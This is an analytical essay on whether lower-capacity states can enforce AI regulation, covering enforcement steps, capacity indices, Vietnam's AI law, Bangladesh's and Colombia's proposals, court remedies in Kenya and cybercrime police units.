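# Whether Lower-Capacity States Can Enforce AI Rules

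## What enforcement requires and what state capacity means

Governments began publishing national AI strategies in the late 2010s, and rich countries wrote most of the early ones. Emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Binding law has come more slowly. Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled drafts, and Colombia's House of Representatives is considering a bill. Vietnam's law and Colombia's bill follow the pattern of the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by the harm they can do and puts stricter duties on the riskier ones.

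*Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) argues mainly from the case of Bangladesh. Chowdhury and Das are former Bangladeshi civil servants now at the University of Melbourne. Bangladesh's new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers, and compulsory impact assessments, which are written analyses of a system's risks before anyone uses it. But the country has an income of about US$2,800 a head, and its major government databases cannot exchange data. The paper also cites Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia, where governments announced AI offices or councils that have yet to open. *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act* (Arias Rivera, 2026) similarly argues that the Colombian bill adopts the European structure without the institutions or expertise to run it. *AI Regulation in Africa* (Kinfe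 Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, allAfrica, 2026) argues that copying the European model will not work in Africa.

Enforcement means detecting breaches of a rule, proving them, and then penalizing the offender or getting it to change its conduct. The claim that lower-capacity states cannot enforce AI rules has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, no agency in these states could complete a case against a company under any rule. One documented case of an agency doing so would refute that, at least for rules of the same kind. On the weak reading, these states have written more duties than their agencies can police. That is almost certainly true, but it is also true of richer states. Chowdhury and Das themselves report that only eight of the EU's 27 members had formally designated national enforcement bodies by the AI Act's deadline of August 2025. The interesting disagreement is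 about which duties a given agency could enforce, and against whom.

The evidence in the article also does not fully support its title, because the four main cases are policies and strategies, not binding laws that someone could breach. Chowdhury and Das show that governments failed to build institutions they had announced. This is a good reason to expect weak enforcement later, but it does not show that anyone tried to enforce rules and failed.

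### From a rule to a changed practice

A lender in Manila might use a foreign company's model to score loan applicants. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) point out in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that AI credit scoring already affects Filipinos. In this example, the foreign company is the developer, which builds the model, and the lender is the deployer, which uses it. Because a bad score can shut a person out of credit, a European-style law would class the scoring model as a high-risk system, one subject to stricter duties because of its use.

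The developer and the deployer each hold part of the evidence. The lender knows whom it turned down, while the developer knows what data went into the model and how it performed in tests. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, therefore wants evidence from both the supplier and the bank, hospital or ministry that uses the system. Vietnam's law gives systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, so an existing credit model there would have until September 2027. Kashyap argues that someone should use that time to settle which records each side keeps and hands over.

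Suppose the Philippines passed such a law. To change what the lender does, the state would have to get through seven steps:

1. Rule. The legislature writes a duty that an official can check. "Test the model for discrimination before use and keep the results" is such a duty. "AI must be fair" hardly is.
2. Agency. Some body receives the job, along with people and powers to do it.
3. Detection. The agency learns that something is wrong, from a complaint, an inspection or a newspaper. Rejected applicants may not know that a model scored them.
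4. Evidence. The agency obtains the lender's records and the developer's documents, in a form that a court will accept.
5. Testing. Someone examines the model itself, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's home district.
6. Sanction. The agency or a court imposes a fine, an order or a suspension that the company cannot shrug off.
7. Follow-up. Months later, the agency checks that the lender has changed its practice and that the developer's latest update has not brought the fault back.

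Enforcement can fail often even when each step usually succeeds, because a case must get through all seven. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, a case would succeed with probability 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. At eight times in ten, the figure drops to 21 per cent. If one step never succeeds, no case gets through, however well the state performs the other six. For example, skilled testers can do little if the law gives them no access to the model.

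The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because some steps can substitute for others. A whistleblower's file both reveals a violation and provides evidence of it. A law that requires lenders to prove their models are sound relieves the agency of much of the testing. Companies may also comply because they fear a case, even if no one brings one. A weak step therefore prevents enforcement only where the law provides no way around it.

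### The parts of state capacity

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions. It has several parts, and an agency can be strong in one and very weak in another.

Money is the easiest requirement to measure. According to Chowdhury and Das, Rwanda estimated that its AI policy would cost US$76.5 million over five years and had raised US$1.2 million as of 2023, the policy's first year. Staff and technical skill are separate requirements, since an agency may employ many lawyers but nobody who can query a model. Bangladesh's proposed data governance authority would probably open with a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most with no background in machine learning. Many governments struggle to recruit and keep AI specialists, and so depend more on outside vendors, according to CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*, a civil-society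 project's summary of one international ranking.

Every regulator is short of information. Data on how companies build, train and deploy AI systems is scattered across those companies, if anyone collects it at all, according to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025). A state whose own databases do not connect may also be unable to match a lender's decisions to the people they affected.

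Legal authority is the power to demand documents, enter premises, and fine or stop a company. Independence is the freedom to use that power against someone important. Chowdhury and Das question this independence in Nigeria, where Google committed US$2.1 million to developing the national AI strategy and a Google report recommending cloud services guided the text. Secondment may also weaken independence, though less visibly, because an official who expects to return to a ministry has reason not to embarrass it.

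A lower-capacity state is one whose agencies lack much of what their legal duties require. This is not the same as a poor state, because money can pay for staff and some contracted skill but not for statutory powers or a regulator's independence from the minister. Which shortage matters most is in dispute, and some argue that agencies lack funding and mandate rather than skill. The answer will also differ between agencies of the same state. A central bank that has supervised lenders for decades may be able to handle the Manila case while a new AI office cannot.

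### Unable, unwilling or corrupt

A rule can go unenforced because the agency lacks capacity, the government is unwilling, or officials are corrupt. An agency lacks capacity when it would act but does not have the means, for example when its dozen seconded officials cannot judge the quality of an impact assessment. Governments that have the means are often unwilling to use them because they would have to act against themselves. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance's summary of its index of 135 countries, reports credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of them. Only 18 per cent of the countries require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems, although a ministry can list the systems it has bought without machine-learning staff. Corruption prevents enforcement when, for example, an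 inspector takes a lender's money to close a complaint.

Inability, unwillingness and corruption look the same from outside because no fines appear, but they need different remedies. Training and equipment help an agency that is unable to enforce the rules. They do nothing for an unwilling government, and they may make a corrupt inspector's favours more valuable. One rough test is to compare how an agency treats easy and awkward targets. A regulator that fines foreign app makers but never a ministry has shown that it can run a case.

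Chowdhury and Das insist that the gap they describe is structural and not a matter of political will, but their examples do not settle this. Ghana launched its AI strategy in October 2023, and its cabinet did not approve it until February 2026. That delay could equally reflect a lack of means or other priorities.

### How researchers measure capacity

The best-known number in this debate comes from the AGILE Index, produced by a group of research institutes in Beijing. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, grouped under AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments, and governance effectiveness. None of the indicators counts an AI regulator's staff, budget, inspections or fines. Most of the indicators for instruments are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has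 an AI strategy, a governance body, or a mechanism for impact assessment. A comprehensive AI law in force scores 100 points, a published draft scores 50, and a plan to legislate scores zero. EU members score 100 because of the AI Act, although most had not yet designated anyone to enforce it. The effectiveness indicators cover such things as public trust in AI, the share of women among researchers, and the openness of datasets.

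According to the World Economic Forum article, this index puts middle-income countries over 40 percentage points behind high-income ones in "regulatory implementation capacity", and Chowdhury and Das repeat the claim. The figure deserves caution because Zeng and colleagues give a gap of 20 points for governance instruments, with averages of 58 for high-income countries and 38 for middle-income ones. One of the 17 narrower dimensions within the four headings could well show a wider gap, but none has the name the Forum uses. The nearest, "overall governance readiness", combines general measures such as the World Bank's governance indicators and the UN's e-government index, so it measures the state as a whole rather than the office that would have to investigate a lender.

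The middle-income group scores slightly higher on the governance environment, 72 to 71, partly because a country gains points for having few recorded AI incidents. A country where nobody reports incidents does well on that measure, although the lack of reporting is a bad sign for enforcement.

The Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM) comes closer to enforcement, though it covers cybersecurity, not AI. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at Oxford maintains the model, and its *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM) 2021 Edition* (2021) reports more than 120 reviews in over 85 countries. Reviewers consult officials, companies and civil society in the country and read its documents, then assess capacity in five areas: policy and strategy, culture and society, knowledge, law and regulation, and standards and technology. The scale has five stages, called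 start-up, formative, established, strategic and dynamic. Most indicators are again yes-or-no, and a country must show evidence for every indicator in a stage to reach it.

One part of the model assesses police, prosecutors, courts and regulators separately. At the formative stage, police have limited ability to carry out digital investigations, and any training is ad hoc. At the established stage, they have enough people, procedures and technology to investigate cybercrime, and they can show who has handled each piece of digital evidence. These criteria assess whether an agency can do its job, which the AGILE Index does not assess. However, the results depend heavily on what the people consulted regard as enough.

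*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) argues that CMM scores describe institutions on paper without showing whether those institutions reach households. Both researchers are at Oxford and have worked on CMM reviews. A country can raise its score by passing a data protection law that the people it covers have never heard of. In the researchers' fieldwork in Jordan, household members and visitors were often unaware that smart-home devices were recording them, and had no accessible way to exercise whatever rights they held.

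Albayaydh and Flechais read 15 published CMM country reports. Twelve of them clearly described reporting channels that existed formally but were little used, fragmented or hard to reach, and the other three did so in part. Kosovo's 2019 report described a data protection authority that lacked the resources to carry out its mandate. Rich states can have problems with access too. In Switzerland, according to its report, users might struggle to find the right authority.

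This was a modest check. The researchers picked the reports, used an AI system for a first round of coding that they then verified, and had no independent second coder. The check also partly weakens their argument, since the reviewers had noticed and recorded these failures, which disappear when a reader looks only at the stage a country has reached. The objection still matters for detection, because a regulator that relies on complaints will not hear from people who do not know they can complain. The objection applies at least as strongly to the AGILE Index, because desk research and published datasets are further removed from households than a CMM workshop is.

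Researchers at the Global Center on AI Governance looked for evidence that governments had put their frameworks into operation, through budgets, oversight bodies or programmes. They found it for 55 per cent of active frameworks worldwide and 45 per cent in the Global South. That gap is smaller than talk of unenforceable laws might suggest, but many of these frameworks are non-binding, and funding a framework does not show that a government can penalise violations. In Africa, governments had implemented about 66 per cent of frameworks on labour and skills but only 20 per cent of those on ethics and sustainability, presumably because running a training course is easier than constraining a company or a ministry.

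These countries also differ more than averages suggest. Brazil scores 63.3 out of 100 on the Center's index, eleventh in the world and above Canada, Japan and the United States, while Africa averages 22. Yet Nigeria scores 45.9, just above Singapore and China. Zeng and colleagues place Singapore and China among their "all-round leaders" and rank Brazil towards the bottom of the 14 countries they have scored twice. A country's exact rank is weak evidence because such indices agree only loosely. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven AI-readiness indices that found average correlations of only 33 to 47 per cent.

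Brazil and Malaysia have established ministries, courts and sector regulators that a legislature can task with enforcing an AI rule. South Sudan became independent in 2011, fell into civil war two years later, and is still building basic institutions. States like it barely figure in the AGILE comparison. All 40 countries in that index have a national AI strategy, compared with 73 of the 135 countries that the Global Center examined, and Zeng and colleagues report no low-income group. They find a gap between high-income and middle-income countries, but its true size is uncertain, and the comparison leaves out the states where enforcement is likely to be hardest.

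## Choosing rules that an agency can enforce

Seven steps lead from a rule to a changed practice, and writing the rule takes the fewest resources to get right. It needs no laboratory and few staff, yet drafting largely determines how hard the other six steps will be. Suppose legislators want the lender in Manila to treat applicants fairly. They could make it register its scoring model, forbid it to score people by home district, require a written risk analysis, set a limit on wrongful refusals, or place duties on the foreign company that built the model. An official would need quite different evidence to show a breach of each rule.

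### Five kinds of rule

Most duties in AI laws fall into five kinds, which the table lists roughly in order of how much they demand of the enforcer.

| Kind of rule | What the enforcer must observe | What proves a breach | Skill needed | How the rule fails without the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to register or file | Whether a company that runs a system has filed on time | A system in use and no entry in the register | Clerical work, plus enough knowledge of the market to notice missing names | Careful companies file, others stay invisible, and nobody reads the entries |
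| Ban on a defined use or output | The use or output itself | A saved copy, a contract, a witness | Ordinary investigation, often with recovery of data from devices | Police catch people who share an item and miss whoever made it |
| Duty to write an impact assessment | Whether an assessment exists, and whether it is sound | A missing document, or facts that contradict it | Almost none to spot a missing one; knowledge of the sector and of machine learning to judge a bad one | Companies submit templates and officials file them |
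| Standard of accuracy or fairness | Error rates, often for separate groups of people | Test results or decision records, measured against an agreed threshold | Statistics, and access to the system or its records | The agency accepts the company's own figures or never opens a case |
| Duties on developers of the most capable models | Training, internal safety tests and security | The developer's internal records, or independent tests | Specialists whom few governments employ | The agency takes the developer's safety report on trust |

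A filing duty is easy to enforce against companies that the agency already knows. A central bank has a list of licensed lenders and can quickly compare it with a register. A new AI office has no list of everyone who uses AI, so it may never notice a company that doesn't file. Registration gives later investigators a name, an address and a description to check against the facts, but it does not make a model fairer.

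How easily an agency can enforce a ban depends heavily on its wording. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 Australian law against transmitting sexual material of an adult without consent, including material "created or altered in any way using technology". Under that wording, a prosecutor does not have to prove which tool made an image, or that AI made it at all. The police still have to connect the image to a person, which may require digital forensics, meaning recovering and preserving data from devices and accounts so that a court will accept it.

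Bangladesh's Cyber Security Ordinance of 2025 similarly makes it a crime to use digital tools, explicitly including AI, to create or spread harmful content such as child sexual abuse material and misinformation. Officers can usually recognise abuse material, but a ban on misinformation requires them to decide what is true. A government needs no technical skill to use that discretion against its critics, so a rule that is easy to enforce may still be a bad rule.

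If companies must write impact assessments, any agency can check whether a company has written one, but judging whether it is honest takes knowledge of the sector and the model. An agency without that knowledge will tend to accept whatever it receives, and companies then learn that a consultant's template is enough. Publishing the assessments helps somewhat, because academics, journalists and competitors can do some of the checking.

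Accuracy and fairness standards come closest to what people want from the lender, but they are very hard to enforce when the legislature leaves them vague. A numerical threshold makes them easier to enforce. US employment regulators have long used a four-fifths rule of thumb, looking more closely at an employer if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If the lender approved 60 per cent of applicants from one district and 42 per cent from another, the ratio would be 70 per cent, and an official could calculate it from the lender's records without examining the model. Differences in income might explain the gap, so the ratio is a reason to demand an explanation but does not prove discrimination. Proving it may require testing the model itself.

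Rules for developers of the most capable models typically require them to test for dangerous abilities, maintain security and report serious incidents. To check compliance, an agency needs records held by a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, and specialists who can interpret them, whom those companies also want to hire. A lower-capacity state will probably achieve more by regulating how its own banks and ministries use these models, at least until it can use another government's tests.

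### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam was the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15) in December 2025. The law contains four of the five kinds of rule but no separate duties for developers of the most capable models.

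Viet Nam's AI law has three risk classes (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, English translation on the government's news portal). High-risk systems can cause significant harm to life, health, legal rights or national security. Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems are low-risk.

Providers, the companies that put a system on the market or into use under their own name, classify their systems themselves. They must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any medium-risk or high-risk system before it goes into service. For low-risk systems, the law only encourages providers to disclose basic information. This leaves an obvious gap, because a provider that wrongly classifies its system as low-risk does not notify the ministry. Officials inspect high-risk systems periodically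 but check low-risk ones only after an incident or complaint, or when safety requires it.

The Prime Minister has since narrowed the high-risk class to 46 systems, listed in full in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Transport accounts for 31 of them, mostly in aviation. The rest cover ethnic affairs and religion (seven), education (three), healthcare (two), banking (two) and court proceedings (one). The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins notes in *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) that only listed systems carry the stricter duties.

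A closed list helps an agency with few specialists, because an official can look a system up instead of arguing about what counts as significant harm. But it leaves out a lot, including software that ranks job applicants. It also omits software that reads medical scans, because its two healthcare entries cover surgical systems.

Many entries also apply only when no human reviews the output. If the lender were in Vietnam, its credit model would be high-risk only if the model made the final decision, no credit officer independently approved it, and the loan reached a threshold set by the State Bank. An inspector could check these conditions without knowing any machine learning, for instance by searching approval logs for an officer who approved 400 decisions in an hour. But lenders could cheaply avoid the high-risk label by employing someone to click "approve", and the conditions exclude small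 loans, which poor borrowers are most likely to depend on.

Before a high-risk system goes into service, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. Providers may assess 40 of the 46 systems themselves. The other six need a certificate from a registered or recognised outside body. One is a surgical robot that works without a clinician confirming each adjustment, and another is large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases. The remaining four make or carry out decisions about ethnic policy, benefits and budgets, or infer people's ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes. These are mostly things that only the state does, so the strictest checks will often apply to the government's own systems, where the willingness to enforce is most in doubt.

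Self-assessment covers some safety-critical systems, such as those for automated driving and for keeping aircraft apart. Aviation regulators presumably check much of the aviation equipment under their own rules. In other fields, unless the ministry inspects a system, it may have little more than the provider's word that the system works.

Inspectors can demand technical files, system logs and training data. The law does not oblige companies to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters when they account for a system, but few inspectors anywhere could learn much about a credit model from its parameters. Logs of its decisions are more useful, if the company kept them.

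The implementing decree also requires providers and deployers to report serious incidents. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, they must send a preliminary report within 72 hours if the incident is urgent and within five working days otherwise, then follow up within 15 days. An official can easily prove that a report came late, but it is much harder to learn of an incident that nobody reported.

The penalties are still uncertain. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that a draft of the law would have allowed fines based on a percentage of a large company's global revenue. The final text sets no amounts and leaves administrative penalties to the government. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) reports fines of up to 200 million dong (less than US$8,000) in the digital technology industry from 22 December 2026. A separate statute governs that industry, so the decree may not cover breaches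 of the AI law. If the same ceiling did apply, a large foreign company could treat the fine as a minor expense, and the ministry's power to suspend a system would matter far more.

Vietnam's government has moved faster on content and data. In May 2026 the Ministry of Public Security proposed stricter penalties for spreading false content made with AI, according to Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). By October the government had issued Decree 330, which sets penalties for cybersecurity and data protection breaches, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 330* (2026).

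It is too early to judge how well the high-risk duties are enforced. The high-risk list took effect on 15 August 2026, and existing systems have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Systems launched in the six months after the list took effect also have until March 2027. During the grace period, the authorities can act against an existing system only if it risks serious harm, in which case they can suspend it. The law's general prohibitions have applied since March 2026. Agencies must publish their inspection findings and penalties, so outsiders should eventually be able to count cases.

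### Bangladesh's seven bodies and Colombia's directive

Bangladesh's policy of early 2026 is broader than Vietnam's law and much further from enforcement. It proposes a national large language model in addition to the seven regulatory bodies and the oversight committee, according to Chowdhury and Das. Of the kinds of rule in the table, it relies on the impact assessment, which is easy to complete on paper but whose quality is hard to check. The seven bodies would have to recruit their heads, lawyers and technical staff from the same small pool of people.

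Vietnam's legislators considered an independent national AI committee but left the science ministry to lead instead, VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* reports. A single ministry needs fewer scarce specialists, but it is less independent because it leads on both building up the country's AI infrastructure and penalising those who misuse AI. Chowdhury and Das want Bangladesh to have one well-funded regulator with real authority, and to start with two or three sectors. They would also connect the government's databases and train civil servants before ministries deploy AI. Their advice on sectors resembles what Vietnam did with its list, although 31 of the list's 46 entries are for transport, which may not be where people meet AI most often.

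Colombia's Congress is considering a bill that follows the European model, but the Attorney General's office and the Ombudsman have issued a narrower rule, Joint Directive 007 of 2025, which covers only algorithmic systems that the state uses. According to Adams and colleagues, public bodies must publish each system's purpose, the data it uses and who developed it. The directive also provides for an analysis of each algorithm's impact, and for access to the source code or a meaningful explanation.

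The publication duty suits a weak enforcer very well. Two existing watchdogs issued it, and the main breach is a missing entry on a website. A journalist who finds a ministry's contract for a fraud-detection system can check whether the ministry has disclosed it. The duty to give a "meaningful explanation" is harder to police because someone has to decide what is meaningful. These duties don't help an applicant whom a private lender has turned down.

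### How much of the new rule-making is binding

Colombia's directive is unusual because most new AI rules outside rich countries are soft law, meaning non-binding strategies, principles and guidelines. The evidence comes from the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 135 countries by the Global Center on AI Governance. Its researchers looked for frameworks, government action, civil society activity and government misuse of AI between November 2023 and September 2025, and identified 376 frameworks.

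The index has five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. Within each, government policy makes up 60 per cent of the score, wider conditions such as the rule of law 30 per cent, and civil society's role 10 per cent. A country then loses points for credible evidence that its government has used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks. The index does not assess individual AI systems or companies, and it does not cover Vietnam's law, which the National Assembly passed ten weeks after the data window closed. Colombia's directive dates from the last day of that window.

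The policy part covers 17 topics, from children's rights to public procurement. Between the two editions, the average number of topics on which a Global South country had frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7, or 83 per cent. In the Global North it rose from 8.2 to 11.1, or 35 per cent. But 78 per cent of the Southern cases were non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the North. Adams and colleagues also counted 76 gains in enforceability, cases in which binding rules newly covered a topic in a country. Of these, 67 were in the Global North and nine in the Global South.

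The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of the North's 67 gains, because the researchers counted it in each of 21 member states and across up to ten topics. Without it, the gap narrows to 16 gains in the North and nine in the South, though nine is still few for 98 countries. A gain in enforceability also does not mean that anyone is enforcing the rule, as the EU's delays in naming enforcement bodies show.

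Adams and colleagues found more direct evidence of weak enforcement among governments that have a framework. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops to implement one, but only 28 had an independent oversight body, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation.

In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, disputes that weak capacity explains the lack of binding rules. He argues that Southern governments lack bargaining power because they depend on technology they cannot yet replace. Peru's 2025 decree supports his view. It sets binding rules on 13 of the 17 topics, more than any other Southern country's, which shows that a government outside the rich world can draft such rules. The index does not show whether Peru can enforce them. Dhar's explanation and the usual one, weak capacity, can also both be true, because a regulator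 that cannot prove a case has less bargaining power.

### Copying the form without the function

In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for copying an institution's form without its function. They compare the copies to harmless snakes that have evolved the colours of venomous ones.

No one has to act in bad faith for this to happen. Donors, investors and the compilers of indices can see a statute or an office much more easily than they can tell whether inspections work, so they reward the statute or office. A government earns much of that credit by passing the law and opening the office, which is far easier than building an agency that can inspect effectively. The new office then makes the failure harder to notice. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also warn of "premature load bearing",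 in which a young agency that receives too many tasks too soon may collapse under them, and its staff learn to ignore the formal rules.

Bangladesh's policy fits this description quite well. German and UN agencies helped design it, its proposals resemble those of a much richer regulator, and it would give seven new bodies a lot of work at once. Some indices directly reward the form of regulation, as the AGILE Index does by giving points for having an AI law.

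Still, the concept of mimicry is easy to overuse, because every new agency looks like mimicry before its first case. Copying is also a sensible way to save drafting time. Vietnam adopted the European idea of risk classes but changed it considerably, with a closed list and a compensation rule of its own, which suggests that its drafters were thinking about how the law would be used. Budgets, appointments and completed cases would show whether these laws are mimicry, but for most of them that evidence does not exist yet.

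Lawyers who advise companies might notice early when an institution exists only on paper. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, asked Nigerian lawyers about their country's readiness. They invited about 400 members of a WhatsApp group, all admitted to the bar between 2005 and 2007, and 27 completed an online form between February and June 2024. In December, seven more lawyers from finance, insurance and other companies joined a focus group.

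The lawyers had little confidence in the regulators. One wrote, "You cannot regulate what you do not understand." A participant from a financial technology company admitted that the company relied heavily on AI and had no formal policy for it. Another worked for a multinational that used its parent company's AI policy without adapting it to Nigeria. Several wanted foreign models adjusted to local conditions, and one suggested starting with less critical sectors.

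This is thin evidence about enforcement. Only about 7 per cent of those invited replied, and people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to reply. Okoro and colleagues call the 27 responses semi-structured interviews, but a form leaves little room for follow-up questions. The paper also attributes some of the focus group's remarks to one participant in the text and another in a summary table. Most importantly, the sample consists of lawyers, mostly corporate and urban, and the study records what they expect of regulators, which may differ from what regulators do. Okoro and colleagues mention that Nigeria's data protection agency fined a major bank hundreds of thousands of dollars two months after the form closed.

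### What courts and citizens can use

A law without a strong agency may still be worth having, because people other than regulators can use it. Kenya's government rolled out Huduma Namba, a biometric identity scheme, before the country had robust data protection law, and the High Court suspended it over privacy violations and the risk of discrimination against some ethnic groups, according to Okoro and colleagues. In October 2021 the court quashed the roll-out of the scheme's cards because the state had not first carried out the data protection impact assessment that a 2019 act required. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights organisation, brought the case.

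No AI regulator took part, and the judge did not have to evaluate the technology. The breach was a missing assessment, which takes the least skill to prove. The High Court's later ruling against Worldcoin, a foreign company that scanned Kenyans' irises, also involved a duty to carry out an assessment.

Under Vietnam's law, if a listed high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must compensate the victim even if the deployer followed every rule. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. The main exceptions are damage that the victim caused intentionally and events beyond anyone's control. A patient injured by a surgical robot would have to prove the injury and its cause, but not a fault in the software. This reduces the ministry's work and gives hospitals and banks a financial reason to question their suppliers.

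Ethiopia's data protection proclamation of 2024 lets people contest decisions that a machine made alone and ask for a human to intervene. Under the Kyrgyz Republic's Digital Code of 2025, people can object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court.

Chowdhury and Das would answer that an unenforced framework does harm by leading citizens to believe they are protected when they are not. They add that the people most exposed to AI, such as rural women and informal workers, are the least likely to invoke the framework. This is a strong objection to Bangladesh's policy, which gives claimants no legal basis to sue. It is weaker against a law that sets definite duties and lets people go to court, as the Kenyan case shows.

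Even there, courts can only partly replace an agency. They usually act after the damage is done. Rejected borrowers may not know that a model scored them, so a right to contest automated decisions needs to come with a duty to disclose their use. Few lawyers would take on a bank over one small loan, so these rights will probably help most where an organisation like Katiba can bring a case that affects many people at once.

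## Building cybercrime police units

The Katiba Institute won its case because a document was missing, but other cases depend on the contents of a phone, a server or a company's logs, which somebody has to recover and explain to a judge. Police in many lower-capacity states began building this ability years before anyone proposed an AI regulator, so their cybercrime units are the closest precedent for AI enforcement.

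Both kinds of agency need technical evidence that is easy to alter or delete. Foreign companies hold much of it, and the people who can interpret it can earn far more at a bank. The agencies may even need the same equipment. In 2023 John Henry Naga, a commissioner at the Philippines' data protection authority, said the authority lacked the equipment to investigate breaches in depth and always turned to police cybercrime units for help, according to ABS-CBN's *PH 'world number 2' in online sexual abuse and exploitation of children*.

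But police mostly investigate crimes after they happen, and the suspects hide. An AI regulator would also supervise lawful products, sold by companies that publish their addresses and want to stay in the market. Some of its work is easier because the lender in Manila cannot vanish like a scammer, and a regulator with the right powers can demand its records without suspecting a crime. Other work is harder. A detective has to show who did something, while a regulator may have to decide whether a model is good enough before it has hurt anyone, which a course in phone forensics does not teach. The record of cybercrime units is therefore a good guide to whether a state can gather technical evidence and keep specialists, but a poor guide to whether it can judge a model.

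### A mandate and enough people

Most states have passed cybercrime laws. By the end of 2025, nearly all UN members had reformed theirs or were doing so, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. In 2025, INTERPOL, which helps national police forces work together, surveyed 49 African member countries. Of the 36 that answered, 83 per cent had a dedicated cybercrime law, according to INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*.

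Police need a lawful way to obtain data as well as a list of offences. The Philippines made cybercrime an offence in 2012, but its Supreme Court's Rule on Cybercrime Warrants took effect only in 2018. The rule sets out how police apply to preserve, intercept, search and examine computer data, and how they must store and destroy it, according to the Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention*. (The Budapest Convention is the main treaty on cybercrime.) Without such a procedure, a defence lawyer can challenge how police obtained the evidence, even when it is damning.

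Many states fall behind on recruitment. Only six of the 36 African countries in INTERPOL's survey (17 per cent) had units of more than 100 people, and many had fewer than ten. A unit of ten has to take complaints, examine devices, write to foreign companies and testify in court. If two officers are on a course and one is giving evidence, much of that work stops. South Sudan's parliament passed a bill in 2025 to create a national cybercrime department, but the country has very few specialists to staff it.

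Larger forces are short of people too. In November 2022 the Philippine police chief, Rodolfo Azurin, said that the national Anti-Cybercrime Group needed 1,500 more people and that he would ask for at least 500 of them the following year, according to the Philippine News Agency. By June 2025 the group had about 800 people in total, roughly half the number he had said it needed to add.

### Laboratories

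In INTERPOL's survey, 94 per cent of agencies reported insufficient digital forensics tools. 78 per cent reported shortages in a category that combines budgets, vehicles, specialist staff and devices for locating phones. This second figure is usually quoted as the share with inadequate budgets, but it is unclear how many agencies were short of money specifically.

According to the report, 22 per cent of forensic units have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and 8 per cent of intelligence analysts have advanced AI expertise. But INTERPOL surveyed countries, and 8 per cent of 36 countries is about three. The second figure probably means that three countries rated their analysts as advanced, which is weak evidence of how many such analysts Africa has.

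All of these answers are self-reported. The survey is part of a programme that provides training and tools, so police forces have some reason to stress their shortages. They may also overrate their skills, since officers who have never examined a deepfake are unlikely to know how well they would do. Thirteen countries did not respond, and the response rate was lowest in East Africa, at 56 per cent. If the weakest forces were the least likely to reply, the true position is worse. Still, the answers are consistent with the previous year's survey. In that survey, 95 per cent of respondents reported inadequate training, limited resources and a lack of specialised tools, and only 29 per cent of countries had a repository for digital evidence (INTERPOL, 2025).

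Where forensic laboratories are scarce, seized devices have to wait for examination. The Philippine group completed 77 forensic examinations in April 2026, according to GMA News' *PNP*. In Operation Red Card 2.0, an eight-week campaign against online scams, police in 16 African countries seized 2,341 devices, or about 146 per country. If every device needed its own examination, 146 devices would take the Philippine group nearly two months, and most African units are a fraction of its size. Investigators can shorten the queue by examining only the most promising phones, but they then have to guess correctly which ones those are. According to INTERPOL's 2026 report, online scam cases often collapse before trial because of gaps in the law on collecting evidence, as well as the shortage of investigators and tools.

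### Prosecutors and judges

A well-equipped laboratory achieves little if prosecutors cannot explain its findings or judges do not trust them, so donors have funded training too. The UK paid for digital evidence training for judges and prosecutors in Nigeria and Kenya. Global Action on Cybercrime Extended (GLACY+), a joint project of the European Union and the Council of Europe, has run judicial courses in several regions.

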